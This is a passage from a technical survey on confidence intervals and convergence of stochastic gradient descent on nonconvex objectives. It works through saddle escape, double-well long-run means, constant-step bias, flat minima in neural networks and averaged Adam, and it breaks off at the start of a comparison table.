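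It is also hard to tell from a run whether it has left the saddle. At a distance of 0.1 from the saddle above, the average gradient along the downward direction is 0.05, while the noise on a single observation has standard deviation 1. It would take about 1,500 gradients at that point to distinguish the average from zero. Many convergence guarantees do not distinguish saddles from minima either. Wu (2026), in *Ordinary Nonconvex SGD under Distance-Dependent Moments*, proves that the expected average squared gradient over a run of T steps is at most of order T^(−1/3), even when the noise grows with the distance from the start. A run that stays near a saddle also has a small average squared gradient, so this bound cannot confirm that a run has reached a minimum.

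Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, suggest running SGD in two phases. The first uses a constant step size η to bring the run close to a local minimum, and the second decreases the step size as in the strongly convex case. Starting the average at the second phase excludes the iterates near saddles, provided that the first phase was long enough. Ge and colleagues prove that the first phase needs at most order 1/η² steps, ignoring logarithms, with at most order 1/η at each saddle. The constants depend on the number of parameters, the curvature and the size of the noise, so the theorem does not give a specific number of steps.

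Falling into the wrong basin can delay a run far longer than a saddle point can. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues show in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* that with a constant step size η, the average time to reach the global minimum grows exponentially in 1/η. In their example the time is roughly exp(2h/(ησ²)), where h is the height the run must climb to leave a worse minimum. With h = 0.05 and σ = 1, the exponential is about 22,000 at step size 0.01 and about 485 million at 0.005. They also ran SGD 500 times at each step size on a test function with three minima. The times formed two clusters, roughly matching the runs that went straight to the global minimum and those that first fell into another basin, so no single discard length suits both.

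Discarding a fixed share of the run has a predictable effect. Dropping the first half, for example, protects against any delay that ends by the midpoint and makes the standard error 41% larger. It does not help if the run reaches its last saddle point after the midpoint.

### When escape is certain

According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, noise should intuitively keep a process from settling at an unstable point, but the right conditions on the noise are difficult to find. Pemantle (1990) proved in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations* that a process with steps of order 1/n cannot converge to an unstable point if the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional". In *Do Stochastic Algorithms Fall Into Traps*, Brandière and Duflo (1996) require noise only in a direction that leads away from the point. The linear example shows why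 that can be enough, since only the noise along the downward direction appears in the update for x.

Both results assume that the Hessian at the saddle is invertible, as Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*. This rules out ordinary models such as the two-parameter mixture, whose Hessian at the origin has no inverse because its eigenvalues are −9 along the horizontal axis and 0 along the vertical axis.

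Ge and colleagues allow the Hessian at the saddle to be singular. They require that every point with a small gradient either has substantial downward curvature or lies close to a minimum around which F is strongly convex. They also add a random vector of length 1 to every gradient, which guarantees noise in every direction. They prove escape only with high probability, and the step size must shrink to zero as the permitted probability of failure does.

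Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that SGD avoids strict saddles with probability 1 for step sizes proportional to k^(−α), with any α up to 1. Their theorem also covers connected sets of strict saddles, such as ridges. It assumes that the gradient of F and the noise are bounded and that the noise has at least a fixed average size in every direction at every parameter value. *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2023) drops the boundedness assumptions and proves the same result for two variants of SGD with momentum. These theorems describe where a run ends but don't bound the time it spends near a saddle.

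The noise condition can fail, as it does at the origin of the mixture, where the gradient is zero on every observation. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that a stored data set typically gives noise in every direction if it has at least as many observations as the model has parameters. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples does not have noise in every direction, because its gradient noise at any parameter value lies in a subspace with fewer than 50,000 dimensions. The run may still escape the saddle point if the noise has a component in the downward direction, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

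### Saddles without downward curvature

The theorems above exclude non-strict saddles, such as the one x² − y⁴ has at the origin. The gradient along y is −4y³, which is almost zero near the saddle, so at first mostly the noise moves the run along y. With unit noise and step size 0.01, the run takes about 810 steps on average to get 1 unit away along y, compared with about 590 for the strict saddle with curvature −0.5. At step size 0.001, the averages are about 26,000 and 8,200 steps. As the step size η shrinks, the escape time grows like η^(−3/2) at the non-strict saddle but only like (1/η) log(1/η) at the strict one.

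Some non-strict saddles can trap a run permanently. The function x³ + y² has a zero gradient at the origin, although it decreases without limit as x becomes more negative. A run with positive x moves towards the origin and slows down on the way. With step sizes proportional to k^(−α), its distance from the origin is of order k^(−(1−α)), while the remaining noise can move it only by order k^(−(α−½)). If α is above ¾, the remaining noise shrinks faster than the distance, and the run has a positive probability of converging to the origin. If α is below ¾, the noise eventually carries the run past the origin.

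This calculation is rough, but an exact result exists for a related process, an urn whose mix of colours changes by steps of order 1/n. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991) considers points that attract the process from one side and repel it on the other. It shows that whether the process can converge to such a point depends on whether the strength of the attraction is below or above ½.

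Ge and colleagues tested SGD on tensor decomposition, which splits a multi-way array of numbers into simple components. With the usual objective, the squared reconstruction error, SGD often made little progress for long periods and did not always converge within 10,000 steps. They think the likely cause was non-strict saddles, which lack significant negative curvature. With an objective they designed to have only strict saddles, SGD always converged within 10,000 steps.

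### What saddles cost in the proof

Saddles also limit what Zhong and colleagues can prove about their covariance estimate, which comes from randomly reweighted copies of the run. The proof assumes noise in every direction and strict saddles only. Let λ be the downward curvature that every saddle is guaranteed to have, and let C be an upper bound on the absolute curvature anywhere. The theorem then requires

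½ < α < 1/(2 − λ/(10C + λ)).

Since λ cannot exceed C, the upper limit is at most 11/21, or about 0.524. If λ is a tenth of C, the limit is 0.5025.

For α in this range, Zhong and colleagues prove that the last iterate has a mean squared error of order n^(−α) over the runs that converge to a given minimum. This is the same order as for strongly convex objectives. The expected error of the covariance estimate is at most of order

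n^(−(1−α)) + n^(−(2α−1)) + n^(−α/2),

apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the last exponent. When α is at most 11/21, the middle term is the largest, and the bound falls no faster than about n^(−1/21). Halving it takes about two million times as many steps.

Without saddles, α can be anything between ½ and 1, and at α = ⅔ all three terms are about n^(−1/3). Halving the bound then takes eight times as many steps. This rate is faster than the n^(−1/8) that Chen and colleagues proved for batch means on strongly convex objectives. The bound assumes an unlimited number of copies. With 500 copies, the variance estimate has a random error of about 6%, however long the run is.

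The slow rate comes from the restriction on α. The middle term reflects the linearisation error and disappears if the objective is exactly quadratic around each minimum. The bound then improves to about n^(−0.26), even with saddles.

The restriction may be an artefact of the proof. To bound the expected error, Zhong and colleagues must show that runs from any starting point get close to a minimum within a certain time with high probability, which they do by extending the technique of Ge and colleagues. They expect a more refined proof can weaken the restriction, and name α = ⅔ as a goal. Mertikopoulos and colleagues have already obtained the n^(−α) rate for the last iterate with α up to 1, but only for runs that start close to a minimum and stay there.

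Simulations by Zhong and colleagues also suggest that the bound is far too pessimistic. They used α = 47/92, for which the bound falls only as n^(−1/46), yet the covariance intervals in the five-parameter mixture were mostly accurate.

The restriction applies only to intervals built from the estimated covariance. The proof for intervals built from the quantiles of the copies holds for every α between ½ and 1.

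## Constant step sizes and the long-run average

The limit theorems for averaged SGD assume decreasing steps. With a constant step size, the iterates keep fluctuating. They form a Markov chain, because each iterate depends only on the previous one and a fresh observation. Under suitable conditions, the chain has a long-run distribution, meaning that the share of time it spends in any region approaches a fixed value, whatever the starting point. The average of the iterates then converges to the mean of that distribution, and a confidence interval built from the run is an interval for that mean.

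In the problem of estimating a population mean, the long-run mean is the target itself. On an objective that is not quadratic, it usually differs from the minimum. Take the double well

F(x) = (1 − x²)²/4,

which has minima at 1 and −1, each with curvature 2, and a hilltop at 0. Suppose that the gradient noise is normal with variance 1, the step size is 0.05 and the run stays near 1. The objective is steeper to the right of 1 than to the left, so the iterates spend slightly more time on the left, and their average settles near 0.98. After 100,000 steps, the standard error is about 0.0016 and the 95% interval is 0.98 ± 0.003. The minimum lies about 12 standard errors from its centre. A longer run makes this worse, because the interval shrinks and the shift does not.

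The shift is roughly proportional to the step size. For strongly convex objectives, Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach therefore run SGD at step sizes η and 2η, double the average from the first run, and subtract the average from the second, which removes most of the shift.

Momentum, which adds a share of the previous update to the current one, also changes the long-run mean. *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum* (2026) proves that the averaged iterates are asymptotically normal from any starting point, provided that the effect of the starting point fades geometrically. The centre of the limiting distribution depends on both the step size and the momentum, so two users with different settings may be estimating different numbers.

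### When there is a single long-run distribution

Yu and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for constant-step SGD on objectives that may be neither convex nor smooth. They make three assumptions:

- The gradient grows at most linearly, so that ‖∇F(θ)‖ ≤ L(1 + ‖θ‖) for some constant L.
- Far from the origin, the gradient pulls the iterates back. For some positive constants c and b, ∇F(θ)ᵀθ ≥ c‖θ‖² − b at every θ. This condition is known as dissipativity.
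- The gradient noise has mean zero, is independent from step to step, and has a root mean square size of at most M(1 + ‖θ‖). Part of its distribution also has a density that is positive everywhere.

Dissipativity replaces strong convexity. It requires a pull only at a distance and allows any shape near the origin. Their example is x² + 10 sin x, which satisfies the condition with c = 1 and b = 25 because

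x(2x + 10 cos x) ≥ 2x² − 10|x| ≥ x² − 25.

Every point with zero gradient then lies within √(b/c) = 5 of the origin. This function has two minima, near −1.3 and 3.8.

Under the noise assumption, a single step can land anywhere with positive probability, so a run can't stay in one basin forever and the chain can't split into separate parts.

If the step size is also below c/(3L² + M), the chain has exactly one long-run distribution and approaches it at a geometric rate from any start. For a function φ that grows at most linearly, such as one coordinate of θ,

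√n ((1/n) Σφ(θₖ) − π(φ)) → N(0, s²) in distribution,

where π(φ) is the mean of φ under the long-run distribution. The variance s² is the long-run variance of φ plus twice the sum of the covariances between its values at iterates 1, 2, 3 and more steps apart.

The result depends heavily on the noise. Shirokoff and Zaleski (2024), in *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyze the same double well with noise equal to +λ or −λ with equal probability. The steepest slope between a minimum and the hilltop is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. If λ is smaller, each side of the hill has a stretch where every step leads back down, so the run never crosses. Each well then has its own long-run distribution, and the average converges to a different value in each. If λ is larger than 0.385, enough steps in the same direction carry the run over the top, and there is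 only one long-run distribution. The number of long-run distributions does not depend on the step size, provided the step size is below an upper limit.

In another of their examples, an eighth-degree polynomial has its global minimum at 0 and two worse minima at ±1.35. When λ is between about 1.47 and 1.85, the noise can push a run out of the global minimum but not back in, so no long-run distribution includes the best parameter value, even for a run that starts there.

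Gradients from a stored data set take only finitely many values at any given θ, so their noise lacks the density that Yu and colleagues assume. Such a run may then have one long-run distribution or several, depending on the size of the noise and the slopes between the basins.

### How far the long-run mean is from a minimum

Yu and colleagues also bound the bias, which is the difference between a function's long-run mean and its value at a point where the gradient is zero. The bound depends on the shape of F near that point. In the table, φ is any function whose values at any two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

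| Further condition on F | What the bound limits | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bias of φ | A constant, whatever the step size |
| One minimiser, with ∇F(θ)ᵀ(θ − θ*) at least proportional to the distance from it | Bias of φ | η |
| One minimiser, with ∇F(θ)ᵀ(θ − θ*) at least proportional to the squared distance from it | Bias of φ | √η |
| Squared gradient at least proportional to the excess loss (the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition) | Average excess loss | η |
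| Convexity | Average excess loss | η |

The √η in the third row is pessimistic for the mean of a smooth problem because it also has to hold when φ is the distance from the minimiser, which includes the scatter of the iterates. In the run near 1 with step size 0.05, the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.11, while the mean shifts by only 0.02.

The last two rows allow many minimisers and don't show which parameter values the run visits, so they support a statement about the loss but not an interval for a parameter.

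The bound is weaker at a minimum without curvature. With x⁴, the pull is proportional to the fourth power of the distance, and the same theorem gives a bound of order η^(1/4). *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) identifies the limiting shape of the long-run distribution in such cases and finds that the fluctuations are larger and generally not normal. Cutting the step size by a factor of 100 shrinks the scatter tenfold at the minimum of x² but only about threefold at the minimum of x⁴.

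Yu and colleagues tested the central limit theorem on two robust regressions with ten coefficients. The first uses the loss log(1 + r²), where r is the residual, plus a small quadratic penalty. The second uses a loss that levels off for large residuals, so corrupted observations have little influence. They repeated each experiment 4,000 times and plotted the distribution of the rescaled average of ‖θ‖. Runs from two starting points gave visibly different distributions after a moderate number of steps, but with more steps the distributions coincided and looked normal. Step sizes of 0.2 and 0.3 gave distributions with different centres, as the theory predicts.

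In one version of these experiments, each step used two fresh observations. Two observations can move the ten coefficients only within a plane, so the noise has no density in ten dimensions, which violates the noise assumption. The averages still looked normally distributed. The assumption is probably stronger than necessary, since the noise reaches every direction within several steps.

To measure the bias, they needed an objective with a known minimum, so they replaced the regressions with simpler functions such as ½log(1 + ‖θ‖²) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ is now the size of the penalty. Larger steps reduced the error faster at first but left a larger bias at the end. These functions are not convex, but their gradient is zero only at the origin, so the experiment does not test objectives with several minima.

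### Two wells and a mean between them

If the noise in the double well is normal, all the assumptions about the noise hold, and the run occasionally crosses from one well to the other. In the long run, by symmetry, it spends half its time in each well and its mean is 0, the top of the hill between them.

With noise of variance 1, the run switches wells once per million steps on average when the step size is about 0.053. At that step size, the long-run density at 0 is about 1/12,500 of the density at either minimum, so the run is hardly ever near 0, its long-run mean.

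To find the standard error, treat the position as simply +1 or −1 and let r = 10⁻⁶ be the probability of a switch at each step. Every switch reverses the sign, so positions j steps apart have correlation (1 − 2r)ʲ. The variance s² is therefore

1 + 2[(1 − 2r) + (1 − 2r)² + …] ≈ 1/r = 1,000,000,

and the standard error of the average is 1,000/√n. After 100 million steps it is 0.1, and a correct 95% interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the average. A run that stayed in one well for 100 million steps would have a standard error of 0.00005.

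The theorem holds, and the interval contains the long-run mean 95% of the time. However, the long-run mean has the highest loss of any parameter value between the two minima, and the interval contains neither minimum.

Shorter runs don't have even this guarantee. A run of 100,000 steps has a 90% chance of staying in one well. If it does, its average is near 0.98 or −0.98, and an interval based on the path has a half-length of about 0.003. That interval is far from the long-run mean, and it also misses the minimum because of the shift described above. A run of a million steps has a 37% chance of never switching wells. If it does switch, its average can lie almost anywhere between the wells, and the distribution of that average is far from normal.

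Local minima can differ in depth. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) shows that the share of time SGD spends near each connected set of zero-gradient points is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where η is the step size and E is an energy that depends on both the objective F and the noise. If the noise is normal with the same variance σ² everywhere, E is 2F/σ². For every local maximum or saddle point, there is some local minimum near which SGD spends exponentially more time.

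If a slight tilt makes the well near 1 deeper than the other by 0.05, a run with step size 0.05 spends about 88% of its time in the deeper well, and its long-run mean is about 0.75. At step size 0.025, it spends 98% of its time there, and the mean is about 0.97. Smaller steps bring the long-run mean closer to the best minimum only if the noise is similar everywhere. When the noise varies, the minimum where the run spends the most time may not have the lowest loss, because a run leaves a noisy minimum more easily.

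Azizian and colleagues illustrate their result with Himmelblau's function, a standard two-dimensional test function with four minima where the loss is zero. If the noise is normal and equal in all directions, the long-run mean at small step sizes is near (0.8, 0.3), where the loss is about 140.

### How long a run takes to switch

With normal noise, the time between switches grows like exp(2h/(ησ²)), the same rate as for leaving a worse minimum. For the double well, the hill has height h = ¼ and σ = 1, and a classical formula from physics gives a factor of about 4.4/η in front of the exponential.

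| Step size | Average steps per switch | Steps for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,000 | 700,000 |
| 0.05 | 2 million | 200 million |
| 0.025 | 90 billion | 9 trillion |

Halving the step size squares the exponential, so shrinking the step to bring the long-run mean closer to the best minimum soon makes that mean impractical to estimate.

For the function x² + 10 sin x, the theorem guarantees a unique long-run distribution when the step size is small enough, but no actual run would reach it from the worse minimum. With normal noise of variance 1, the constants are L = 10, c = 1 and M = 1, so the step size must be below 1/301. To leave the worse minimum, near 3.8, the run has to climb 4.8 units. At that step size, the average time to do so is a number with more than 1,200 digits.

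For general objectives, Azizian and colleagues' later paper on convergence time bounds the average time to reach a global minimum. For any positive tolerance ε and a small enough step size η, that time lies between exp((E − ε)/η) and exp((E + ε)/η), where E now measures the hardest climb the run may face on the way. That climb may be off the direct route. In their test function with three minima, some runs first fall into a deeper well on the other side, and the climb out of it dominates the average time. E is zero from every starting point only when every local minimum is global, and the time then grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η.

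These results assume light-tailed noise. If very large gradients are common enough, a run can leave a well in a single jump. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) shows that the time to leave a well is then of order η^(−τ), where the tail index τ is smaller when very large gradients are more common. With τ = 1.5, halving the step size makes the wait about 2.8 times as long, compared with almost 300 times as long when the step size falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the table above.

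Many users clip their updates, shortening any that exceed a threshold. A run may then need several large jumps in quick succession to leave a well. If it needs J jumps, the time to leave is of order η^(−(J(τ−1)+1)). In the double well, the hilltop is 1 unit from each minimum, so a threshold of 0.4 requires three jumps. With τ = 1.5, the time is of order η^(−2.5), so halving the step size multiplies it by about 5.7.

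Escaping a wide well takes more jumps than escaping a narrow one, so as the step size shrinks, a clipped run spends almost all its time in the widest wells. Wang and Rhee simulated this on a function with four minima. With clipped heavy-tailed noise, the run hardly ever visited the two narrower minima, and with light-tailed noise it stayed in one well.

Heavy tails therefore allow SGD to reach its long-run distribution, but they do not make the mean of that distribution a useful target. If one well is wider than all the others, the clipped average converges to a value near that well's minimum, which may have a higher loss than other minima. If two wells are equally wide, as in the double well, the mean still lies between them.

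### Intervals for the long-run mean

The central limit theorem gives a confidence interval only if the user can estimate s² or cancel it. To do this, Yu and colleagues suggest adapting the online batch-means estimator to a constant step, running several chains in parallel, or using bootstrap copies or branching runs. They leave the theory of all three to future work.

With a constant step size, the correlation between iterates does not last longer as the run goes on, which makes batch means simpler in one respect. The batches still have to be much longer than the time between switches. In the double well with one switch per million steps, batches of 10,000 steps would miss almost all of the variance.

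Zhu, Lou and colleagues found accurate coverage from six parallel runs on a nonconvex problem, the first robust regression, at nominal levels of 95%, 99% and 99.9%. They used two observations per step, a step size of 0.3 and a start at (1, …, 1). The target was the long-run mean of ‖θ‖, which they computed by simulation. Yu and colleagues' method, which takes subsamples from a single chain, reached the nominal coverage much more slowly.

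The target in this experiment is the long-run mean of ‖θ‖, which differs from the length of the true coefficient vector because random scatter in ten coordinates makes a vector longer on average. Under a linear approximation that ignores the penalty, the long-run mean is about a tenth larger than the true length. The intervals are accurate for this mean, which depends on the step size and the batch size as well as on the data.

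The method also depends on how quickly the effect of the starting point fades, and it seems to fade quickly in this regression. In the double well, if six runs of 100,000 steps all start at 1, there is a 55% chance that none of them switches wells. The six averages then agree closely and give a narrow t-interval around 0.98, far from the long-run mean of 0. Scattering the starting points over both wells gives a very wide interval that usually contains 0, as in the symmetric mixture. The user can still learn from the disagreement between the runs that there is more than one well.

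Zhu, Lou and colleagues also tried a nonconvex problem whose parameters users do want to know. A receiver estimates a three-dimensional position and the offset of its clock from noisy distances to randomly placed sensors. The true position was (50, 50, 50) metres, the clock offset was equivalent to 5 metres, and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 10 metres. With decreasing steps and averaging, the 99% intervals from six parallel runs contained the true coordinates at about the nominal rate. The runs all approached the same solution, so the spread between them measured only sampling error.

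### Certifying a small gradient

A user who does not know which minimum a run is near can still bound the size of the gradient. Aolaritei and Jordan (2025), in *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences*, construct an upper bound on the step-size-weighted average of ‖∇F(θₖ)‖² over the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at all steps simultaneously. The user can check it after every update and stop as soon as it falls below a chosen tolerance, a procedure that would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound.

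Write gₖ for the gradient on observation k, H for the sum of the step sizes so far and Q for σ²G² times the sum of their squares, where G is an upper limit on ‖∇F‖ along the run. The bound is

(1/H) [4√(Q(log(2/δ) + log log(e + Q))) + F(θ₁) + (L/2) Σηₖ²‖gₖ‖²].

If Q is below 2(log(2/δ) + 1), that value is used instead. L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and σ² bounds the gradient noise, which must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The objective must be non-negative. The first term accounts for the random fluctuations, and the other two come from adding up how much each step can lower the objective.

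Suppose that L = 2, σ = G = 1, F(θ₁) = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, with one parameter and a constant step size of 0.05. The bound is about 0.14 after 10,000 steps and 0.06 after a million, and it never falls much below 0.05. This floor comes from the run itself, because on a quadratic with curvature 2 the squared gradient of the iterates averages 0.05 in the long run at this step size. To guarantee a smaller gradient, the user has to decrease the steps. If they are proportional to k^(−α), with α between ½ and 1, the bound shrinks like n^(−(1−α)).

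The user has to supply L, σ, G and the starting value of the objective, which SGD does not compute. If the user underestimates any of them, the guarantee may fail.

Aolaritei and Jordan point out that, without further structure, even a correct certificate that the gradient is small does not measure the distance to any particular point where the gradient is zero. A small gradient also does not distinguish a minimum from a saddle point or a maximum.

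## Flat directions and neural network weights

Neural networks usually have flat directions. The Hessian A then has no inverse, so the sandwich covariance does not exist, even for a run that converges to a minimum.

### A mean written as a product

Take the mean problem again, with observations y of mean 1 and standard deviation 2, but fit the mean as a product ab of two parameters. The loss on one observation is ½(ab − y)², and the objective, apart from a constant, is

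F(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2.

Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, including (1, 1) and (2, ½), so the minima form a curve. At (1, 1) all four entries of the Hessian equal 1. Its eigenvalues are 2 in the direction (1, 1), along which the loss rises, and 0 in the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve.

All four entries of S equal 4, the variance of y. Let Δa and Δb be the errors of the averaged estimates. The last step in the proof of the limit theorem, A√n(θ̄ₙ − θ*) → N(0, S), then reduces to

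√n(Δa + Δb) → N(0, 4).

Near (1, 1), the error of the product ab is approximately Δa + Δb. After 10,000 observations, ab has a standard error of 0.02, the same as the sample mean. This sum does not determine the error of a or b alone.

Software may still return a standard error for the parameter a. If the plug-in estimator raises the zero eigenvalue to a small constant δ, the standard error is 0.01 for every δ, because the gradient noise at (1, 1) has no component along the valley. It describes only how the estimate moves across the valley. The position along the valley depends mainly on the starting point. If r = ab − y is the residual on one observation, a step of size η subtracts ηrb from a and ηra from b, which multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r².

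A run that starts at (1, 1) therefore keeps a equal to b and gives an interval of 1 ± 0.02 for a. In a run that starts at (2, ½) with step sizes 0.1k^(−¾), a² − b² shrinks by about a tenth on average, and the run ends near (1.91, 0.52), with an interval for a of about 1.91 ± 0.005. More data shorten both intervals but do not bring them closer together. Both runs give the same interval for the product ab, about 1 ± 0.04.

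### Rescaled, reordered and duplicated units

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs max(wᵀx, 0), where x is the input and w is the vector of input weights. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight v. Doubling w and halving v leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss has a valley for each active hidden unit, like the one for ab. If a network has 1,000 such units, the Hessian of its loss has at least 1,000 zero eigenvalues at every minimum. Reordering the units also leaves the output unchanged, but it produces separate equivalent minima, as label switching does in a mixture model.

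Many users add a penalty on the squared weights, which removes the rescaling valley. Among the pairs with ab = 1, a² + b² is smallest where a and b have equal size. The penalty still leaves a flat direction if the network has more units than it needs. Suppose the network has two units where one with weights (w, v) would be enough. The units √c(w, v) and √(1 − c)(w, v) together produce the same output for any c between 0 and 1. Their penalties are c and 1 − c times the original penalty, so the total penalty does not change either.

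A network with a smooth activation function can still have flat directions. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, use the small network γ + δs(α + βx), where s is the logistic function. If δ = 0, the output is γ for any α and β. If β = 0, the output is the constant γ + δs(α), and the data determine only that combination. The derivatives with respect to α, γ and δ are then constant in x, and only the derivative with respect to β varies, so the 4 × 4 Fisher information matrix has rank at most 2. Ordinary logistic regression has only α and β, and its Fisher information is invertible unless x is constant.

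Chatterjee and Sudijono also prove that if x helps to predict the mean of y at all, the best-fitting network with at least one hidden layer does better than a constant prediction, under mild conditions. This is not true of a smooth model that has invertible Fisher information at a constant fit and whose parameters are close whenever the functions they produce are close. For some non-constant relation between x and y, the best fit of such a model is a constant. Logistic regression, for example, misses a probability that rises equally on both sides of zero. Rewriting a network to satisfy these two conditions would make it miss some relations too.

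### A limit theorem for a surface of minima

Dereich and Kassing (2019), in *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Averaging for Stable Manifolds*, give up the single target and prove a limit theorem for minima that form a smooth surface. They assume that F curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to the surface, and consider the runs that converge to some point on it. Let pₙ be the point of the surface nearest to the average θ̄ₙ. Then

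√n(θ̄ₙ − pₙ) → N(0, A⁺SA⁺) in distribution,

where A⁺ inverts the Hessian in the perpendicular directions and is zero along the surface. The Hessian and the noise covariance are those at the point where the run ends, so the limit can differ between runs.

The average converges across the surface at the same rate as it would to a single minimum. In the ab problem at (1, 1), the average lies about 0.014 from the valley floor after 10,000 steps, which gives an error of 0.02 in the product. The excess loss also behaves as it would with a single minimum. Its expected value in the limiting distribution is 0.0002 here, the same as for the sample mean.

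The theorem compares the average with pₙ rather than with the point where the run ends, because no gradient pulls the iterates back along the surface. Suppose that F(x, y) = x²/2, the gradient noise has variance 1 in both directions, and the step sizes are k^(−0.8). The y-coordinate only adds up noise, and its final value has a standard deviation of about 1.5 around the starting value, however long the run. After 10,000 steps, the average of y is still about 0.10 from that final value, while the average of x is about 0.01 from zero. There is no standard error for y, because every value of y is equally good and each run settles at a different one.

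Drift along the surface also limits the choice of step size. When iterates spread out along a curved valley, their average lies slightly off the valley floor, just as the average of points on an arc lies inside the arc. The spread is of order n^(−(α−½)), and the average is off the floor by an amount of order n^(−(2α−1)), the square of the spread. This error is negligible next to 1/√n only if α exceeds ¾, whereas α above ½ is enough for a single minimum. Dereich and Kassing require α between ¾ and 1 in the smoothest case, and a narrower range for rougher surfaces.

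They also discard early iterates. In the smoothest case, the number discarded must grow faster than n^(1/(4α−2)) but more slowly than n. For a million steps, n^(1/(4α−2)) is 100,000 at α = 0.8 and about 5,600 at α = 0.9.

These conditions may be stronger than necessary for rescaled units. Rescaling leaves the loss on every observation unchanged, so each gradient is perpendicular to the valley and the gradient noise does not push the run along it. The ab run moved along the valley only through the small effect of the factor 1 − η²r². However, noise that a user adds to the gradients to escape saddle points does push the run along the valley.

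*Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* restates a test for whether minima form such a surface. If F has continuous second derivatives and its squared gradient is at least a positive constant times the excess loss near the minima, then the minima form a smooth surface and the curvature perpendicular to it has a positive lower bound. In the ab problem, the squared gradient is 2(a² + b²) times the excess loss, so the condition holds near the valley. It can fail in a network with duplicated units, because different valleys meet where one copy's weights are zero, and the set of minima is not smooth there.

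For some models, we can treat all equivalent parameters as a single point. For example, *low-rank matrix sensing* fits a large matrix through smaller factors, and rotating the factors leaves the matrix unchanged. *Asymptotic Normality of Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Sensing via Riemannian Geometry* (2024) removes the directions that correspond to rotations and recovers asymptotic normality in the remaining directions.

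The same idea gives standard errors without removing anything. If a quantity g(θ) is constant along the surface, its gradient is perpendicular to the surface, and its standard error is approximately

√(∇gᵀA⁺SA⁺∇g / n).

The product ab is one example, and a network's prediction for a given input is another if all points on the surface give the same predictions.

### Averaged Adam

Most people who train deep networks use Adam, a variant of SGD that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba proposed in 2014. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It moves each parameter against the first average divided by the square root of the second, which makes the steps relatively smaller for parameters with large gradients.

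*Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* (Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) proves that averaged Adam also has a normal limit at the √n rate, among the runs that converge to a given point θ*. The limiting covariance is H⁻¹Γ(H⁻¹)ᵀ, where H is the derivative of Adam's average update at θ* and Γ is a noise covariance that accounts for Adam's memory of earlier gradients. The theorem requires every eigenvalue of H to have a negative real part. This makes H invertible, so the theorem does not cover flat directions.

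The point θ* is where Adam's average update is zero, but the gradient of F may not be zero there. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adam symmetry theorem* that, when estimating a mean from data that take only two values, Adam converges to the mean for every batch size if and only if the two values are equally likely.

Adam misses the mean because each gradient also enters the average of squares by which Adam divides it. This shrinks large gradients slightly more than small ones, and in skewed data the largest gradients all have the same sign. Suppose an observation is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 0.1. With one observation per step and a common setting that keeps 99.9% of the old average of squares at each step, Adam converges to about 0.0996. The standard error of a sample mean falls to the size of this shift, about 0.0004, after about 570,000 observations.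 In longer runs, the confidence interval keeps narrowing around the shifted value instead of the mean. Averaging the gradient over M observations per step divides the shift by about M.

Dereich and Jentzen report that in their group's earlier simulations, averaging all Adam iterates equally reduced the error for strongly convex problems but not for deep networks. Averages that favour recent iterates, such as the mean of the last 1,000, often did better than Adam alone. They suggest that the network's weights seem to diverge to infinity during training, so an equal-weight average lags behind. A run that diverges has no θ*, so a theorem about runs that converge does not apply to it. The theorem also does not cover an average of the last 1,000 iterates. With decreasing steps, the memory eventually becomes much longer than 1,000 steps, and the average is then no more precise than a single iterate.

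### Uncertain weights, certain predictions

Most work on uncertainty in neural networks concerns predictions, because the data can determine a prediction even if they do not determine the weights. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) studies the Bayesian posterior of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on the squared weights. As the number of observations grows, the variance of the predictions goes to zero, but the variance of the weights does not. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge rather than noise in the outcomes, therefore persists in the weights, although many researchers expect it to vanish as data accumulate.

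If two copies of a unit with five inputs split its output between them, the share c contributed by one copy has mean ½ and standard deviation 0.19 in the limiting posterior. More observations do not narrow this distribution, because the fit and the penalty are the same for every value of c.

Rügamer checked the theory by sampling from posteriors for 64 to 16,384 observations. The data came from a network with five hidden units, and the fitted networks had five to 40. The distribution of the shares closely matched the theory for groups of two to 14 copies. In networks with exactly five units, the predictions converged to the truth as the number of observations grew, but the total variance of the weights stayed constant. The variance within any one ordering of the units vanished, leaving only the variance between orderings.

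Weight uncertainty still matters when another procedure uses it. For example, some methods for learning several tasks in sequence use it to decide which weights to protect. In one of Rügamer's experiments, the variance due to non-identifiability distorted these decisions and restricted later updates too much. Correcting for this variance improved learning of the new tasks.

An interval for a prediction can refer to the average outcome for an input or to a single new outcome. The methods also differ in the randomness they measure.

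| Method | Randomness it measures | What the interval covers | Proof of coverage |
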